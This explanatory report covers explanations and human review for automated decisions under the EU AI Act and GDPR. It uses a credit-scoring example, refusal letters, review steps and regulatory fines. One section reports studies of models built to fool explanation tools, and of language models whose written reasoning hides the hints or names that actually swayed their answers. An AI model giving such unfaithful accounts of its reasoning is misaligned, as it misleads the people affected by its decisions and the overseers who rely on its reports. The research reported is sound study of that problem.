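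The lender must give the explanation even if a software company built the model. A lender that can't get the reasons from its supplier will be in breach, so the contract should guarantee access to them. The article sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Article 86 has no date of its own. But according to recital 40 of the European Union's amending regulation, the first three sections of the Act's third chapter don't apply to listed systems until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the deployer's duty to tell people about its use. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could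 answer that legislators postponed the other duties but not the duty to explain. The lender would be wise to have explanations ready now, since it needs them for the GDPR anyway.

### Factors, counterfactuals and formulas

Suppose the lender's model uses only three facts: monthly income *I* and debts *D*, both in euros, and the number of missed payments *M* in the past two years.

Score = 350 + 0.1 × *I* − 0.01 × *D* − 30 × *M*

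The lender approves applicants who score 500 or more. One applicant has a recorded income of €1,400, debts of €3,000 and one missed payment, which gives her a score of 430. The software misread her payslip, and her real income is €2,400.

| Form of explanation | What she would read | What she still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | Low income, a missed payment and existing debts | Which income figure the lender used, and how far she fell short |
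| Counterfactual | With an income of €2,100, we would have approved you | Why the lender gives income so much weight |
| Full formula | The equation above | Very little with three facts, but almost everything with 300 |

A list of main factors is the easiest explanation to write, but the order depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Compared with someone who earns €2,600, owes €2,000 and has missed no payments, she loses 120 points for income, 30 for the missed payment and 10 for debts. Compared with someone who earns €1,500 and has no debts or missed payments, she loses 10 points for income, 30 for the missed payment and 30 for debts. Both lists are accurate, but the second would lead her to pay her debts, which wouldn't help.

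*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change in the input that would have led to a different outcome. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union indicated that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation of a credit profile. Such an explanation tells the applicant what to check or change, and the lender can give it without publishing the formula.

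A counterfactual can also mislead, because there are usually several and a lender could choose the one least likely to prompt a complaint. An applicant can't act on "If you were ten years older", although it may reveal something the lender would rather hide. Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that made no difference. Even without any debts or missed payments, this applicant would have scored 490 and the lender would still have refused her, and knowing this could save her months of effort.

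Experts and regulators need the full formula. The Vienna court's expert wanted the credit agency to disclose it, along with the woman's value for each factor and other people's scores for comparison. A specialist could use this information to check the agency's account, which a counterfactual alone doesn't allow. It makes sense to give the applicant a short explanation and keep the formula, with its version number, for anyone entitled to check it.

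### A poor and a good refusal letter

Suppose that software refused this applicant without a reviewer. A poor letter might read:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time. We based our decision on a range of factors, including your financial circumstances and our internal lending criteria. For security reasons, we cannot provide further details. We wish you every success.

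The letter hides the fact that software made the decision, and "careful consideration" suggests that a person did. It contains no fact that she could correct. A better letter would be:

> Our software refused your application for a €5,000 loan on 3 March. No member of staff took part in the decision. The software used a monthly income of €1,400, which it read from the payslip you sent us. It also used debts of €3,000 and one missed payment in the past two years, both reported by your credit agency, whose address is below. The main reason was your income. If it had been €2,100 and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. Paying off your debts would not have changed the result. If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, you can reply to this letter or call the number below. A member of staff who can overturn the decision will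 listen to you, look at your documents and send you an answer with reasons within a month. We will keep your application open in the meantime. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

She would notice the wrong income in seconds, mainly because the letter states the recorded figure. A counterfactual without that figure would only puzzle someone who earns €2,400. The letter leaves out the score and the threshold because a competitor that collected enough letters containing both could work out the weights of such a simple model.

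### Whether explanations match what the model computed

The lender can verify that the good letter is accurate by changing the income in a copy of the file to €2,100, running the same version of the model and seeing whether it approves the application. Explanations that don't come from the model itself are less trustworthy.

Developers often use tools such as LIME and SHAP, which change a model's inputs many times and estimate from the outputs how much each fact mattered. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can hide discrimination from these tools. They built models that discriminated by characteristics such as race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that the tools generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. The researchers designed these models to deceive, so the study is not evidence that lenders do the same. Honest use has problems too. Satyapriya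 Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that different tools often disagree about which factors mattered most for the same decision, which means an organisation can pick the explanation it prefers.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can give fluent reasons for an answer without mentioning what influenced it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

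The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks come closest to a real decision about a person. The names on the CVs affected the models' choices, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An employer that copied such reasoning into a rejection letter would give the candidate a false explanation, even if the employer believed it.

Newer models may give more accurate reasons for their decisions, but an employer can test its own system instead of assuming this. If the stated reason is a lack of management experience, the employer can add that experience to the CV, run the comparison 20 times and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the employer shouldn't give that reason. The test can't rule out that an unstated factor, such as the candidate's name, also affected the result.

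### How to carry out a human review

The applicant replies to the good letter and encloses her payslip. The review has eight steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **Receive the request.** The lender records the date and the complaint, in whatever form it arrives. This step fails most often because people don't know they can ask. An Italian delivery company that closed riders' accounts sent them messages that, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, did not tell them that they could contest the decision or ask to have the account restored.
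2. **Pause the effect where possible.** A welfare agency can keep paying a benefit until the review ends. The lender can't suspend a refusal, but it can keep the application open at the same interest rate. Michigan's unemployment agency did the reverse and took the money first.
3. **Assign someone who isn't bound by the first result.** If a reviewer confirmed the refusal, a colleague should take the case. In a team of five this gives only partial independence, as nobody likes to overrule the person at the next desk. It fails completely if managers count overturned decisions against the team.
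4. **Hear the person.** The reviewer asks what the applicant thinks is wrong before forming a view. A web form that offers four reasons for complaining will miss the fifth.
5. **Look at fresh evidence.** The reviewer opens the payslip itself. If she only reruns the model on the recorded income of €1,400, it will produce 430 again, and the lender will tell the applicant that it has "carefully reviewed" her case.
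6. **Decide.** With the right income, the score is 530 and the lender approves the loan. The reviewer must also be able to depart from a correct score, for example if a hospital stay explains the missed payment. She can't if the software accepts only corrected data.
7. **Give reasons.** An applicant who loses needs them more than one who wins. The reasons should answer the point she raised. A standard paragraph suggests that nobody considered it, and leaves her with nothing to take to a regulator.
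8. **Feed the error back.** The lender finds out why the software misread the payslip, looks for other files with the same fault and reopens them without waiting for complaints. This is the easiest step to skip, since the applicant already has her loan and the staff who handle complaints may never speak to those who maintain the software.

A lender that cannot do all this for every complaint could resolve those about obvious factual errors in minutes and reserve half-hour reviews for disputed cases. It should not drop the hearing or the last step, because they give the lender information it cannot get any other way.

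### How often people ask, and how often they win

Figures on reviews of automated decisions are scarce. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many requests they receive or how many decisions they change.

The best large-scale figures on challenges to refusals come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, examined Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose. In 2023 the insurers decided nearly 50 million requests to approve treatment in advance and refused 3.2 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The insurers used software in some of these decisions, but KFF's figures don't separate those decisions from ones made by staff.

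The 82% figure may overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed once a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But roughly 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If one in nine of those was wrong, more mistakes went uncorrected than were corrected on appeal.

A high success rate for appeals therefore reflects badly on the original decisions, even though it looks like proof that the appeals work. A low success rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, and the lender could resolve the ambiguity in the same way, by planting errors among the cases it reviews.

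### Fines for missing explanations and reviews

German regulators have fined two financial companies for not explaining credit card refusals. The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 on 31 May 2023, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. The authority's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", as quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

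Hamburg's authority announced a larger fine of €492,000 on 30 September 2025. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a finance company's software had refused several customers' applications despite their good credit, and the company did not give them enough information when they asked why. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* calls the company's replies boilerplate, much like the poor letter above. The company accepted the fine, which was considerably lower because it had cooperated and improved its procedures.

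Italy has imposed bigger fines on delivery platforms. In 2021 its data protection authority, the Garante, fined Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches. Foodinho used software to rate riders and allocate orders. The Garante accepted that this was necessary for the riders' contracts, so the automation itself was lawful, but Foodinho broke Article 22 because riders had no way to reach a person, give their view or contest a decision. In the same year the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, partly because it had not given about 8,000 riders clear information about the algorithm that managed their shifts (Hunton, *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*).

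Foodinho's breaches continued after its first fine. In 2022 the company deactivated a rider's account after he died in a road accident, which prompted a new investigation, according to ID Tech's *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*. The Garante (2024) records that inspections began that December. In its decision of 13 November 2024, it again found no provision for human intervention and fined the company €5 million. The fine covered several kinds of breach and came to at most €143 for each of Foodinho's more than 35,000 riders. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho chose not to contest the corrective measures and to pay the fine in reduced form. The measures require Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and give riders a way to obtain human intervention, which will probably help riders more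 than the fine.

A rough calculation shows that the financial deterrent is weak. If the lender spends 150 hours a month on reviews at €40 an hour, the reviews cost €72,000 a year. A fine the size of Hamburg's would pay for almost seven years of them. The lender would therefore save money, on average, by ignoring requests unless its chance of such a fine was at least 15% a year. Few companies can face a risk that high, given how few fines regulators have imposed.

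Individuals can also claim damages, but the sums are small. A regional court in Bremen awarded a man €1,000 over an automated SCHUFA score that had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

Regulators sometimes accept automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that Austria's authority found no valid exception for the credit agency KSV1870's automated scoring, but accepted that Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy company, needed automated checks to conclude contracts. The company had argued that checking 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. When a regulator accepts this argument, customers get no human check before the decision, so they depend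 entirely on the explanation and the review afterwards.

### Errors that affect whole groups

Critics of these rights object that people use them one at a time, while software makes the same mistake thousands of times. The lender's figures support this objection. If one in ten of the 735 wrongly refused applicants asks for a review and 80% of those reviews succeed, the lender corrects 59 refusals and leaves the other 676 in place.

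The critics' stronger point is that explaining one person's decision doesn't reveal discrimination across a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that a woman whose bank refuses her a loan online can't see whether its system refuses a disproportionate share of women. The bank may not know either. A perfect explanation of her own case wouldn't show this, because every fact in it could be correct even if the system discriminates.

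Defenders of individual rights reply that one complaint can expose a fault that affected many people. This argument is convincing when the fault is visible in a file. Suppose that misread payslips caused 200 of the lender's wrongful refusals. Even if each of those applicants had only a 1% chance of complaining, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. A lender that properly carried out the last step of the review would then find the other 199. The Foodinho investigation similarly began with one rider's account and grew to cover tens of thousands of riders.

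Answering individual challenges doesn't expose bias when no single file contains a visible error, as with the lender's higher rate of wrongful refusals in group B. Counting complaints by group wouldn't reliably reveal that gap either, because one group may complain less. The lender therefore needs its bias checks whether or not anyone complains.

Organisations can bring challenges that individuals can't. In the SyRI case, the judges ruled the two individuals' claims inadmissible, but the civil society groups won. The GDPR lets nonprofit bodies complain on people's behalf, and datenschutz notizen describes campaigners and regulators now putting pressure on credit scoring across Europe. These groups still need initial cases, which come from people who asked for an explanation and kept the letter.
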